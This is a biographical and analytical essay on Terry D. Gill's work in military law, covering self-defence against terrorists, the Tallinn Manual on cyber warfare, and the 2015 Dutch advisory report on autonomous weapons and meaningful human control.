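# Terry D. Gill: career in military law and route to questions of military AI

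## Education, Utrecht and the first years in the Amsterdam chair, to 2004

Terry Douglas Gill, born in the United States in 1952, is emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam and formerly held the same chair at the Netherlands Defence Academy. He specialises in the law on when a state may use armed force and how its forces must then behave. Much of the debate on military AI concerns that law. An army that lets software propose or attack targets is still bound by the rules on targets, and lawyers have to work out what those rules require of the people who build, buy and use the software. Gill came to this question after decades of work on older ones. In 2015 he was a member of a committee that advised the Dutch government on autonomous weapons, and in a farewell lecture at the Defence Academy in 2019 he named artificial intelligence among the technologies that researchers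 there were studying.

### Two bodies of law

Jus ad bellum is the set of rules on when a state may use force against or in another state. The United Nations Charter generally prohibits such force, but allows it when the Security Council authorizes it and, under Article 51, in self-defence against an armed attack. A state may also operate on foreign territory with the consent of the government there. Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning no workable alternative exists, and proportionate to the attack or threat as a whole.

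International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight during a conflict and binds both sides equally, whoever started it. Three of its duties matter most for targeting. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality, here applied to a single attack, means avoiding civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking care to reduce civilian harm, for instance by checking what a building is before bombing it.

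If one state invades another to seize a province and its aircraft destroy a column of the defender's tanks on an empty road, the strike is lawful under IHL because tanks are military targets and no civilian is near. It still violates jus ad bellum because the invader had no right to use force.

### Utrecht and Nicaragua v. United States

Gill first studied political science, taking a degree at the University of Amsterdam, and then received a doctorate in international law and international relations from Utrecht in 1989, according to *prof. dr. T.D. Gill*, his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors. Little else is on record about the years before 1985, when he became assistant professor of public international law at Utrecht. According to the Amsterdam Centre for International Law, he later became associate professor and stayed until 2013, so he worked at Utrecht for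 twelve years while also holding the Amsterdam chair.

Gill's doctoral thesis examined litigation strategy at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, through a single case, Nicaragua's suit against the United States. In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and in early 1984 it had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued that April. Alain Pellet, one of its lawyers, later called the application a "winning-bet" (Pellet, in *Introduction from the Podium*). Suing was a risk because the Court can judge only states that have consented to its jurisdiction.

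The United States disputed that point, arguing in its pleadings to the International Court of Justice that Nicaragua had signed the protocol of the Court's predecessor in 1929 but never ratified it. Nicaragua's declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction had therefore never taken effect, the United States argued, and a state that was not itself bound could not bring it before the Court. The judges disagreed in November 1984, and the United States withdrew from the proceedings two months later. The Court continued without it, as its Statute allows, and on 27 June 1986 ruled largely for Nicaragua. The United States had claimed that it was helping El Salvador resist an armed attack, because Nicaragua was supporting Salvadoran rebels. The Court held that supplying rebels with weapons may be unlawful but is not an armed attack. The American lawyer Highet wrote in *Evidence, the Court, and the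 Nicaragua Case* that this was by far the "heaviest" case the Court had ever decided in the absence of a party.

The dispute involved several hard choices of litigation strategy. Nicaragua had to decide whether to sue a superpower that might ignore the judgment, and the United States had to decide whether to contest jurisdiction, defend its conduct on the merits, or leave the case. Other states had to decide whether to seek to join. El Salvador tried in 1984, but the Court turned it away at that stage. *Third Party Intervention in Contentious Proceedings at the International Court* (Gill, 1988) deals with third parties of this kind, also in the context of litigation strategy.

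Leo Bouchez and Shabtai Rosenne supervised the thesis, according to the book review *Litigation Strategy at the International Court* (1992). Rosenne, an Israeli diplomat and jurist, was a leading authority on the Court's procedure. In the year Gill received his doctorate, he and Rosenne also published the fourth edition of Rosenne's handbook on the Court, and Gill edited a further edition in 2003. This work dealt more with courts and procedure than with military law, but the case Gill studied had required the judges to say what counts as an armed attack and who can commit one, and he would need that part of the judgment again.

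### The Amsterdam chair and the right of self-defence

The University of Amsterdam appointed Gill to its chair in military law on 1 September 2001, ten days before al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. His inaugural lecture on 20 September 2002, *The 11th of September and the International Law of Military Operations* (2002), was about the war in Afghanistan, where American and allied forces had been fighting for almost a year. Gill used "international law of military operations" as a name for the mix of legal fields that such a war calls for, and he spent much of the next decade developing it into a field of its own.

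Gill's first problem was that international law had developed as law between states, and al-Qaeda was not a state. He conceded that before the attacks lawyers were divided on whether a state could invoke self-defence against a terrorist group. Israel and South Africa had made many of the claims, which made the question harder to judge dispassionately, and most terrorist violence had been small enough to leave to the criminal law. But he denied that the division amounted to a prohibition. The Charter does not require an armed attack to come from a state. Governments that condemned earlier strikes against terrorists, such as Israel's 1985 bombing of the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia, had objected mainly to the scale of the response or to weak evidence.

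Much of the argument rests on the *Caroline* incident of 1837. Private sympathizers were using the *Caroline*, an American vessel, to supply a rebellion in Canada. British and Canadian marines boarded it at night on the American side of the border, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, and two of the crew died. In the correspondence that followed, the two governments set out the conditions of necessity and proportionality that lawyers still use. Gill pointed out that neither government suggested that only an attack by a state could justify self-defence. This is a fair reading of the letters, but it is an argument from silence, drawn from a period when no treaty yet banned war, so it gives only limited support to an interpretation of the UN Charter, written in 1945.

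Gill also relied on the Nicaragua judgment, in which the Court had accepted that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands abroad to do what an army would do. This precedent fits less closely, because the Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda but nobody had shown that it sent the hijackers, and the same judgment held that merely supplying or supporting armed groups is not an armed attack. Gill acknowledged that the circumstances differed, but argued that a terrorist group that was a government's partner, or even dominated it, should be treated the same as a group under a state's control.

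He drew from this a way of sorting cases by the conduct of the host state. A government that gives a terrorist group significant support becomes responsible for the group's acts and may be attacked in self-defence. If the government is not complicit but is "unable or unwilling" to stop a group that poses a serious threat, the victim state may use force against the group and its bases, but not against the host state's own organs and army. If the government is able and willing to act, self-defence gives other states no right to intervene. They may offer help, but need the government's consent to intervene.

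The main objection at the time came from Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and the first president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. On 12 September 2001 the Security Council passed a resolution that both recognized the right of self-defence and called the previous day's attacks a threat to the peace, a phrase that allows the Council to take collective measures itself. Cassese found this "ambiguous and contradictory", and feared a dangerous broadening of self-defence at the expense of the existing legal order. Al-Qaeda was reportedly present in some sixty countries, so it was unclear where the right to use force would end.

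Gill replied that the law as it stood on 10 September already allowed self-defence against such an attack, so the Council had broadened nothing. He saw no contradiction in supporting a military response while also ordering states to freeze terrorist funds and deny safe haven, since both were needed. He argued that the sorting by host state limited where force could be used among the sixty countries, because most of their governments were neither accomplices nor helpless, and force on their territory would be illegal without their consent.

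This answer is convincing on the Council's powers but weaker on the risk of abuse, because the state that wants to strike usually also decides whether its neighbour is "unable or unwilling", and Gill offered no check on that judgement beyond a demand for reasonable evidence. The Court did not settle the matter in his favour, since its July 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory described Article 51 as concerned with an armed attack by one state against another.

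The lecture then turned to whether the war in Afghanistan was necessary and proportionate. Gill readily found it necessary, because the United States and its allies had told the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and shut down its activities, and the Taliban had refused. Proportionality was harder to establish. Gill defined it as a rough parity between the scale and effects of the attack and those of the response, and concluded that removing a government from power met the test. That conclusion follows only because he also counted the threat of further attacks and refused to treat proportionality as a comparison of the numbers of dead.

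Gill was much stricter about what should come next. Early in 2002 President George W. Bush had described Iraq, Iran and North Korea as an "axis of evil", and an attack on Iraq was being openly discussed. Gill accepted that a state may use force before it is attacked, but only within the limits of the *Caroline* correspondence, when an attack is imminent. In his view, a hostile government's development of weapons of mass destruction did not meet that standard. Action against such a government would need the Security Council's approval, which Gill thought right given the high stakes and the potential for abuse. Iraq was invaded without that approval six months later, in March 2003. In his 2019 farewell lecture, Gill said that the invasion had "lacked any clear basis in international law".

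### The law that applied to al-Qaeda and the Taliban

Self-defence allowed the war, but in the lecture Gill treated how the parties had to fight it as a separate question. He considered that question easy to answer for Afghanistan, because an international armed conflict existed and IHL applied once American forces attacked another state on 7 October 2001, whether or not anyone recognized the Taliban as a government.

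The difficult case was a strike on terrorists in a country whose own army stayed out of the fighting. The Geneva Conventions apply to conflicts between states, but they also cover the occupation of territory that meets no resistance. Gill argued from this that it would be illogical for the law to protect people in territory that foreign troops had occupied without a shot, but to leave people in a legal vacuum during a series of air strikes. He rejected the use of Common Article 3, which sets out minimum protections for conflicts that are not international, because he did not consider a war across borders internal. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2006 and applied Common Article 3 to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

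Gill also described how American forces chose their targets. Staff compiled a folder on each strategic target, with intelligence on its location, its defences and the civilian objects nearby, and a lawyer reviewed it. Military lawyers and planners also kept a list of places that could not be attacked, such as hospitals and schools, and checked that none were on the active target list. Lawyers took part again when the results of a strike came in. Guided weapons had risen from about 10 per cent of the munitions used in the Gulf War of 1991 to more than 70 per cent in the air campaign over Afghanistan. Gill concluded from this that the campaign had probably respected IHL for the most part, though no thorough assessment of it had yet appeared and he relied in part on American military sources, including a retired air force officer. He called the continued use of air power after March 2002 "more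 questionable", because the large battles were over and fewer clear targets remained. A note to the printed text records a mistaken attack on a wedding party that summer, which killed an estimated 40 Afghan civilians.

He criticized the treatment of prisoners. Washington had refused prisoner-of-war status to both the Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees at Guantánamo. Gill thought that Taliban soldiers were clearly entitled to it, as were al-Qaeda members who had fought in units integrated into the Taliban forces, since many armies enlist foreigners. Other detainees might be "unlawful combatants", who could be prosecuted simply for fighting but were still entitled to humane treatment. In cases of doubt, the Third Geneva Convention required a tribunal to determine each captive's status and protected the captive until it did. The United States had held over a thousand such hearings in the 1991 Gulf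 War, and Gill called its failure to hold them now a "significant and highly regrettable shortcoming". He also objected to the special military commissions that President Bush had ordered for trying suspects, because they lacked independence and allowed no appeal to an independent court. He preferred the ordinary federal courts, courts martial, or an international tribunal created by treaty between the United States and its allies.

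Gill continued to work on the question of who counts as a fighter. According to the Amsterdam Centre for International Law, from 2003 to 2008 he belonged to an expert group of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the TMC Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague. The group worked on "direct participation in hostilities", the point at which civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection from attack.

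## Building the law of military operations, and the turn to cyber warfare, 2005 to 2014

In 2005 Gill took a second chair in military law, at the Netherlands Defence Academy, where the Dutch armed forces educate their officers. He left the Academy in July 2019 and kept his Amsterdam chair for another year, according to the Amsterdam Centre for International Law. Military law in the Netherlands had long centred on national law, such as the criminal and disciplinary rules for the country's own soldiers. Gill worked on the international rules that apply to troops abroad, and his post at the Academy brought that work to the people who would have to apply it. His section there taught army and air force cadets in Breda, naval midshipmen in Den Helder, and master's students in military strategy.

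Some of the armed forces' legal advisers came to Gill as researchers. Paul Ducheine had been a legal adviser in the Netherlands, Germany and Bosnia before he was seconded to Gill's chair in Amsterdam from 2003 to 2007. He received his doctorate in March 2008 for a thesis on the use of armed forces against terrorism, according to the University of Amsterdam's notice *Paul Ducheine professor by special appointment of military law of cyber security* (2014). He later co-wrote work on cyber warfare with Gill. In his farewell lecture at the Academy in September 2019, Gill listed other theses from the same period, on stopping drug traffickers at sea, the immunity of soldiers posted abroad and human rights in counterinsurgency.

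### One field out of many

Gill used the term "international law of military operations" (ILMO) in his inaugural lecture, and it was formally defined in a handbook he edited with Dieter Fleck, a German specialist in the same law. The opening chapter, *Concept and sources of the international law of military operations* (Gill and Fleck, 2015), defines ILMO as all the public international law that bears on the legal basis of an operation, its command, the movement of forces to the area, the use of force and treatment of prisoners, the legal status of the troops, and responsibility for violations. The rules come from jus ad bellum, IHL and human rights law, and also from the law of the sea, air law, criminal law, environmental law and the law of international organizations.

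They treat all this as one field for a practical reason. The same troops may fight a battle and an hour later police a street or hand out food, and different law governs each task. The rules are scattered across many treaties and documents. National manuals gather some of them, but mix them with the country's own law and are usually written for only one branch of the armed forces.

Gill and Fleck were less concerned with whether the result counts as a legal sub-discipline, which they thought depended largely on how one defines the term. In 2019 Gill called it a distinct sub-discipline without hesitation. He said he had not invented it, but claimed for himself and his colleagues "some credit for developing the concept" and for spreading it among soldiers and policy makers. The claim is fair. Although armed forces had been using the term "military operational law" for about two decades before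 the second edition of the handbook, and no single rule in it was new, Gill and Fleck added the arrangement and a method for using the parts together. The field's boundary is still loose. The abstract of *Military Operations and the Notion of Control Under International Law* (2021), a volume that colleagues wrote in Gill's honour, places ILMO within domestic public law as well, which the handbook deliberately leaves to each country.

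Gill gave the field a "horizontal" function, which is to find and reconcile all the rules that apply to an operation, and a "vertical" one, which is to turn them into orders that a soldier can follow. He opened the farewell lecture with a clip from *Back to the Future* and compared ILMO to the flux capacitor, the device that makes the film's time machine work. His slide labelled the parts of the device as legal bases, legal regimes and operational directives.

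### From legal basis to rules of engagement

The war over Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, which Gill cited as an operation with a clear legal basis, shows how the scheme works. After Iraq invaded in August 1990, states that came to Kuwait's aid could rely on collective self-defence. The Security Council then adopted a series of resolutions and eventually authorized force. In Gill's view, the right of self-defence operated alongside the Council's measures until they absorbed it. Planners have to settle the legal basis first because it also determines the operation's purpose.

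Several legal regimes applied to the operation against Iraq. While the coalition's troops waited in Saudi Arabia, they needed arrangements on which country's courts could try a soldier for a crime. The law of the sea applied to the warships that stopped cargoes bound for Iraq. Once the fighting began, IHL bound both sides. Gill later used Iraq's Scud missiles as an example of an indiscriminate weapon, because their crews could aim them only at an area, not at a particular target. Human rights law applied wherever a state held people in custody.

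Such rules can conflict, and Gill and Fleck set out steps for resolving this. The lawyer first establishes which rules apply, then checks whether they are compatible, and reads them in context so that each has as much effect as possible. The more specific rule prevails (the principle of *lex specialis*) only if a conflict remains. In combat, the IHL rules on who may be attacked therefore take precedence, but human rights rules that do not conflict with them still apply.

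The last step is to write the rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may use force. They combine law with policy and military considerations. For instance, if an ally objected to the likely deaths, a coalition could forbid its pilots to bomb a city bridge even though IHL would allow it, but it could not permit an attack that IHL forbids. The legal adviser usually sits next to the commander at headquarters during an engagement. The instructions go from headquarters to the ship's bridge, the cockpit and the platoon leader, sometimes as a card that a soldier carries.

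Gill said in the lecture that governments send troops for political reasons, not legal ones. His case for obeying the law rested partly on self-interest, because a state that breaks it loses legitimacy and support. He contrasted the broad backing for the 1991 war with the opposition to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and described how the abuse of prisoners at Guantánamo and Abu Ghraib damaged American prestige. He admitted that his examples were anecdotal. One of them, Russia's annexation of Crimea, counts against him as much as for him, since he conceded that the sanctions and isolation that followed had not changed Russia's behaviour. The examples support the view that violations harm the state that commits them, but they give much weaker support to the view that this harm deters a determined government.

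He expected some international order based on rules to survive, though perhaps not the one of the past seventy years. China and Russia saw several crucial rules differently from the Western states that had sponsored them, and some Western states had weakened the law's standing. He said lawyers were adapting the rules to developments such as cyber warfare and unmanned and autonomous systems. The Academy's researchers were working on these, as well as on artificial intelligence and the biological enhancement of soldiers.

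### The Handbook, the research groups and the Yearbook

*The Handbook of the International Law of Military Operations* appeared in 2010, with a second edition in December 2015. It sets out short numbered rules, each followed by a commentary, and collects the rules in an annex. After a general part, it covers operations under the United Nations system, operations that rest on self-defence or another basis, and sixteen special topics. It closes with the work of the military legal adviser and general conclusions. The rules use "shall" for binding duties and "should" for advice on good practice.

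Many of the contributors were serving or recently retired military lawyers, and the editors wrote mainly for officials, commanders and their advisers. The editors declined to judge whether any particular operation was legal. Where they had to choose, they put clarity ahead of long discussion of disputed points, which helps advisers who need a quick answer. They mark where a rule is controversial, but a reader who wants the best case against their position has to look elsewhere.

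Gill built a circle of researchers around the book. With colleagues, he convened the Netherlands Research Forum on the Law of Armed Conflict and Peace Operations (LACPO), where academics and practitioners meet regularly. The forum existed by 2007, when Jann Kleffner became a co-convenor, according to the Swedish Defence University's *Jann Kleffner CV*. Gill also founded the Amsterdam research programme Law of Armed Conflict and Military Operations (LACMO) and chaired its international network, which links institutions in Europe, North America, Asia and the Pacific. Marten Zwanenburg succeeded Gill in the Amsterdam chair and took over LACMO with it, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Marten Zwanenburg named professor of military law* (2021).

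From 2012 to 2021 Gill was editor-in-chief of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. The volume for 2020 includes an article by Klaudia Klonowska on how states should review the legality of AI decision-support systems, software that analyses data or proposes targets to the people who decide on an attack.

Gill also sat on several groups of experts that tried to state the law where treaties leave it vague. The group on direct participation in hostilities did work that led to guidance the Red Cross published in 2009. Under that guidance, a civilian who joins the fighting may be attacked while taking part, including on the way to and from an attack. The experts had disagreed sharply over members of organized armed groups, and the Red Cross decided that members whose function is to fight may be attacked for longer than a civilian who fights occasionally.

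The Leuven Manual of December 2017, which Gill edited with Fleck and two others, covers the law of peace operations, as the Handbook does for military operations in general. The International Society for Military Law and the Law of War's *Composition of the Group of Experts & Observers* shows that the manual's group included Gill, Fleck and Zwanenburg, and that the United Nations, the African Union and the Red Cross sent observers. Fifteen institutions supported the work, including China's Academy of Military Sciences, according to the society's *The Leuven Manual project ANNEX 2* (2019). Gill also chaired a study group for the International Law Association, a worldwide body of international lawyers, on how the rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to 21st-century warfare. The group reported in 2017, and its report also appeared in the *Yearbook*.

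### Self-defence against an imminent cyber attack

The best known of these groups began in 2009, when the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, invited independent experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare. The group met in Tallinn eight times between 2010 and 2012, for three days each time, and Gill was one of its legal experts. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College directed the project, which produced the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013). Each of its 95 rules needed the agreement of every expert, and a commentary records where they differed. The manual is not binding, and neither NATO nor any government adopted it as its own position.

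The same year, Gill and Ducheine (2013) addressed whether a state may strike first against a cyber attack that it sees coming. *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* starts from the premise that cyberspace has no separate law on force, so the ordinary conditions for self-defense apply, beginning with the requirement of an armed attack.

A cyber operation meets that condition if it kills people or does significant physical damage. Very few of the operations that newspapers call cyber attacks meet it. Data theft and espionage do not, nor did the flood of traffic that disrupted Estonian websites in 2007. Gill and Ducheine would also count an operation that destroys nothing but severely cripples a state's essential functions for a long time and beyond timely repair. They conceded that there was too little state practice to prove this. The Tallinn experts agreed about death and physical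 damage but were divided over this further case, which a Dutch advisory report had accepted in 2011.

The experts also disagreed over whether Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, amounted to an armed attack. Some thought it did. Gill and Ducheine called it sabotage, because nobody was hurt and the programme apparently lost only a few months. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the article that physical damage "of any significance" would definitely be enough for an armed attack. "Sabotage" would have been harder to defend as a full description if a small bomb had wrecked the same machines.

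They returned to the *Caroline* correspondence on the question of when a state may act in self-defence. The Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but they read this to mean that, in law, an attack can occur before the first shot. Their best example is the Netherlands, which declared war on Japan immediately after Pearl Harbor, about a month before Japanese forces moved against the Dutch East Indies. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal treated the declaration as defensive, because the scale of the Japanese offensive made it plain that the colony would be attacked. In their view, a state may therefore act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", once an opponent's intention and capability are clear and waiting would leave no adequate alternative, but not against a danger that might arise some day. Gill had made the same distinction about Iraq in 2002.

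Other lawyers, such as Ian Brownlie, held that the wording of the Charter rules out any defence before an attack begins. None of the Tallinn experts shared that view, and most accepted the window of opportunity test. In an example from their commentary, a state learns of a plan to blow up its main oil pipeline with a cyber attack within two weeks. It does not know which flaw the attackers will use, but it knows where they will meet, and it may strike them there if nothing less would work. The example shows that the test can stretch "imminent" beyond "about to happen", and the case for striking then depends heavily on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The experts noted that the *Caroline* raid answered attacks already under way, which makes it an odd precedent for a right to strike first.

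Gill and Ducheine concluded that a state could seldom lawfully use this right of anticipatory self-defence. They thought that a serious cyber attack would most likely accompany bombs or troops, as in September 2007, when Israel reportedly blinded Syria's air defences by electronic means before it bombed a nuclear site. In such a case the defender can watch the enemy's forces gather, and the cyber element changes little. An attack by computer alone gives no such signs. Tracing data to a machine does not reveal who controls it, and by the time investigators find out, the attack has usually happened, so the response can no longer be anticipatory.

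They thought the attacker would be somewhat easier to identify because few states could mount such an attack. That was a reasonable point in 2013, but it becomes weaker as more states acquire the means. Their conclusion does not depend on it. They argued that a government should focus on protecting its systems and on intelligence, because relying heavily on pre-emption would produce more "cyber insecurity" through mistakes and escalation.

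The Tallinn group also considered whether a state may use force against a group on the territory of another state that did not send it, a question that had occupied Gill after September 2001. A majority accepted self-defence if the host state is unable or unwilling to stop the attack, and a minority rejected it. The majority added that the victim must first demand that the host state end the attack and give it a chance to do so, unless there is no time. Gill's 2002 lecture had not included this condition. The victim still judges its own case, but the condition makes a hasty or convenient judgement harder.

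An updated manual, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, followed in 2017. Schmitt explained in it that a second group wrote new rules for cyber operations in peacetime, while members of the first group approved the changes to its rules on force and armed conflict. Governments had avoided involvement in the first manual, but the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to The Hague to comment on drafts of the second, and delegations from more than 50 states and international organizations came.

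### What counts as an "attack"

Within a war, "attack" has another meaning under IHL. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The duties of proportionality and precaution, and most of the detailed rules that protect civilians from being targeted, apply to attacks. But a computer operation may do great harm without anything that looks like violence.

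The Tallinn experts solved part of the problem by looking at consequences. An operation that opens a dam's gates by computer and floods a valley is an attack, because a bomb with the same result would be one. The experts disagreed about operations that only stop something from working. Most thought that this counts as damage if somebody has to replace physical parts. This majority split over whether having to reinstall the operating system is enough, and a few experts thought that any loss of use should count. If an operation blocked a whole country's email without breaking any equipment, most would not call it an attack under existing law.

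Gill worked through the results of the physical test in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare* (Gill, 2021), a chapter first published in 2015 and later revised. Under this test, destroying hospital records is an attack because patients may come to harm. Deleting a country's register of births or its property records, or cutting off its citizens' access to their bank accounts, might not be an attack, since data has no physical properties and nobody is physically injured. Some scholars answer that data should itself count as an object, which would bring its deletion under the rules on targeting.

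Gill himself reasoned differently. In a footnote, he held that the principle of distinction applies to any military operation whose harm to civilians is more than slight or passing, so deliberately erasing such records is forbidden. If the loss of civilian data is a side effect of an attack on a military target, then in his view the attacker must weigh it under proportionality. His reading of distinction is broader than the Tallinn commentary's, under which the principle prohibits a cyber operation against civilians only if it amounts to an attack.

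The text of the Protocol partly supports him, since its basic rule requires the parties to direct their "operations", and not only their attacks, against military objectives. But he then called the erasure of the records an "indiscriminate attack", which assumes an answer to the question in dispute. He acknowledged that the law was unresolved, and *Twenty years on* (2022) still treats the meaning of "attack" and the protection of civilian data as two of the field's most prominent debates.

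## The Dutch advisory report on autonomous weapons, 2015

### From cyber attacks and drones to the ministers' request

Gill took up the subject of autonomous weapons as an adviser to the Dutch state. He was a member of the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), a group made up mostly of professors that advises the government and parliament. The CAVV has worked several times on military subjects with the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development.

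Gill was one of three CAVV members on the joint committee that prepared the AIV and CAVV's *Cyber Warfare* (2011). Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general, chaired it. The committee started from the view that established principles could deal with the new technology. It counted a cyber attack as an armed attack on much the same terms as Gill and Ducheine did two years later. Even without physical destruction, crippling a country's whole financial system, or the network through which it commands its forces, could qualify, but disrupting bank transactions would not. The committee also accepted much the same "unable or unwilling" rule on armed groups abroad that Gill had defended in 2002, though he was one of twelve people on the committee.

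The CAVV's *Armed drones* (2013) asked whether existing law was adequate for unmanned aircraft too. The CAVV's summary names no members, so Gill's part in the report is unclear. The report stated that the same law governs the use of every weapon, whatever its degree of autonomy. On 7 April 2015 the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, and the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, quoted this statement to the two advisory bodies and asked whether the debate on autonomous weapons gave reason to change it.

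The ministers also asked what such weapons could do, who would be accountable for them, how to respond to a call for a moratorium, and how the Netherlands could contribute to the international debate. A group of organizations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Experts had been meeting since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

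A new joint committee of eight, again chaired by Urlings, prepared the answer. Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner came from the CAVV, and Isabelle Duyvesteyn, Bibi van Ginkel and Mirjam van Reisen from the AIV. The committee consulted four outside experts, including Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organization PAX, which soon became one of the report's critics. The AIV and CAVV adopted the report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), that October. Because the text is collective, no passage can be credited to Gill alone.

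### The weapon and the two loops

Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by people's role in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. People choose the target of a Tomahawk cruise missile. The Goalkeeper, a gun that protects ships, picks out incoming missiles by itself, but its operators supervise it and can shut it down. The Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft, searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those that fit its criteria, and nobody can stop the attack once the weapon is active. The committee defined an autonomous weapon as one that people decide to deploy, but that then selects and attacks targets of a preset type without people being able to stop the attack. Only the Harpy and a few similar weapons met this definition.

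Governments have defined autonomous weapons differently. Enemark compared several definitions in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the British parliament. Since 2012 the United States has classed as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which seems to include the Goalkeeper. The British government reserved the term for a system that understands "higher-level intent", which would exclude even the Harpy.

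The committee put such advanced machines in a separate class of "fully autonomous weapons". These would run the whole process themselves, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place of attack. The committee thought them unlikely in the coming decades and could not see why a state would want one. This left a small group of weapons with narrow tasks, which made the committee's conclusions easier to defend.

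Much of the report depends on a distinction between a narrow loop, in which the weapon itself selects and attacks a target, and a wider loop, which is the whole military process of planning, deciding on and assessing an attack. For the wider loop, the committee used the six steps of NATO targeting as set out in a 2015 paper by Mark Roorda, who later wrote with Gill. An annex lists the legal duties that matter at each step, with a warning that real planning moves back and forth between the steps.

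A hypothetical Harpy mission illustrates the steps. Mobile air-defence radars on a thinly populated coast threaten a coalition's aircraft. In the first step, the commander sets the objective of opening a safe air corridor, and the staff check it against the operation's legal basis and IHL. Next they develop the targets. The radars qualify as military objectives because they guide missiles and disabling them would bring a definite advantage. The staff also list what nobody may attack, including a hospital and a civilian airport's radar.

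The third step is to compare the available weapons. The enemy keeps moving its radars, so a weapon that searches for them has an advantage over a missile that needs a fixed position. But the staff must also find out whether the Harpy's criteria would reliably exclude the airport's radar. In the fourth step, the commander studies the estimates of civilian harm, decides to use the Harpy, and confines it to a stretch of coast far from the airport. In the fifth, the staff program the area, the period and the type of radar, and an operator activates the weapon, which starts the narrow loop. In the sixth, the staff establish what the Harpy hit, whether it harmed civilians and whether the attack complied with the law.

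People make every legal judgement in this example, but they must make any that could prevent harm before the Harpy starts its search. If the enemy parks a radar beside a school an hour later, the weapon cannot weigh the children's lives against the value of the radar. IHL requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive, but nobody could do so here. The committee therefore said that a commander should not deploy such a weapon where the situation may change quickly.

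### Lawful weapons and unlawful attacks

The committee saw no reason to treat autonomous weapons differently under jus ad bellum. Whether a state may use force rarely depends on the weapon it chooses, though a nuclear response to a limited conventional attack would almost always be disproportionate.

IHL bans a weapon outright if its users cannot direct it at military targets alone, if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if they cannot control its effects. Bacteriological weapons, for instance, inevitably spread to civilians, and a computer virus aimed at an army's communications is unlawful if it also knocks out those of the emergency services. Autonomous weapons have little in common except that they select and attack targets by themselves, so the committee found no reason to treat them all as banned. Each type needs its own review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the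 Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check the legality of new weapons. In 2014 the Netherlands had set up a committee of military personnel and defence officials to advise the minister on these reviews.

A broader objection rests on the Martens Clause, an old provision under which the "principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. The committee replied that no rule requires killing to be done face to face, and that armies have fought from a distance since the ballista of antiquity. This answers an objection to distance, but critics of autonomous weapons object mainly to letting a machine choose the target, a choice the crew of a ballista made themselves.

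The committee was much stricter about policing, and cited Gill and Fleck's Handbook on how it differs from combat. Human rights law allows the police to kill only in narrowly defined situations, and they can usually arrest a suspect instead. Where lethal force is unavoidable, the committee wanted it to always remain under human control.

The committee held the people who deploy a weapon in combat responsible for distinction, proportionality and precaution, and expected this to remain so for at least ten years. Existing weapons could recognize certain objects, such as radars or incoming missiles, but the committee thought no weapon in the foreseeable future could tell a fighter from a civilian in a civil war, or an attacker from a wedding guest firing into the air. Proportionality was harder still to automate, because the value of a military advantage is partly subjective and can change within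 minutes.

Commanders therefore have to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, which false targets might fit the criteria, and whether civilians are nearby. If the weapon does not suit the situation, they must not use it. The committee would permit deployment only where it was "almost certain" that no violation of IHL would follow. It thought this would generally be the case at sea, under water, in the air and in sparsely populated areas.

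That test is demanding, and arguably stricter than the one the committee described for attacks in general, which is based on how a reasonable commander would weigh the information available at the time. The difference makes sense because a commander cannot call back a Harpy after launch, whereas a pilot who has misjudged a situation may still be able to break off the attack.

### Meaningful human control

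By 2015 many participants in the debate agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but not on what the phrase meant. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, clearly does not have it. The committee adopted three components from a paper by the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
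- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and the people who use it have proper training.

For the Harpy, the first component would require the commander to understand that activating the weapon amounts to a decision to attack. The second would require the commander to have reliable information about the airport's radar and civilians along the coast, though the commander need not collect it personally. The third would require tests with many kinds of radar signals, and a crew that knows the results.

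Other groups asked for more. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. The Dutch advisory committee objected that armies have lacked such awareness since the invention of the catapult and have only recently been able to abort an attack. This argument is sound for a shell that lands within a minute, but weaker for a weapon that searches for targets over a longer period. The advisory committee recognized elsewhere that the interval between activation and attack calls for more restraint.

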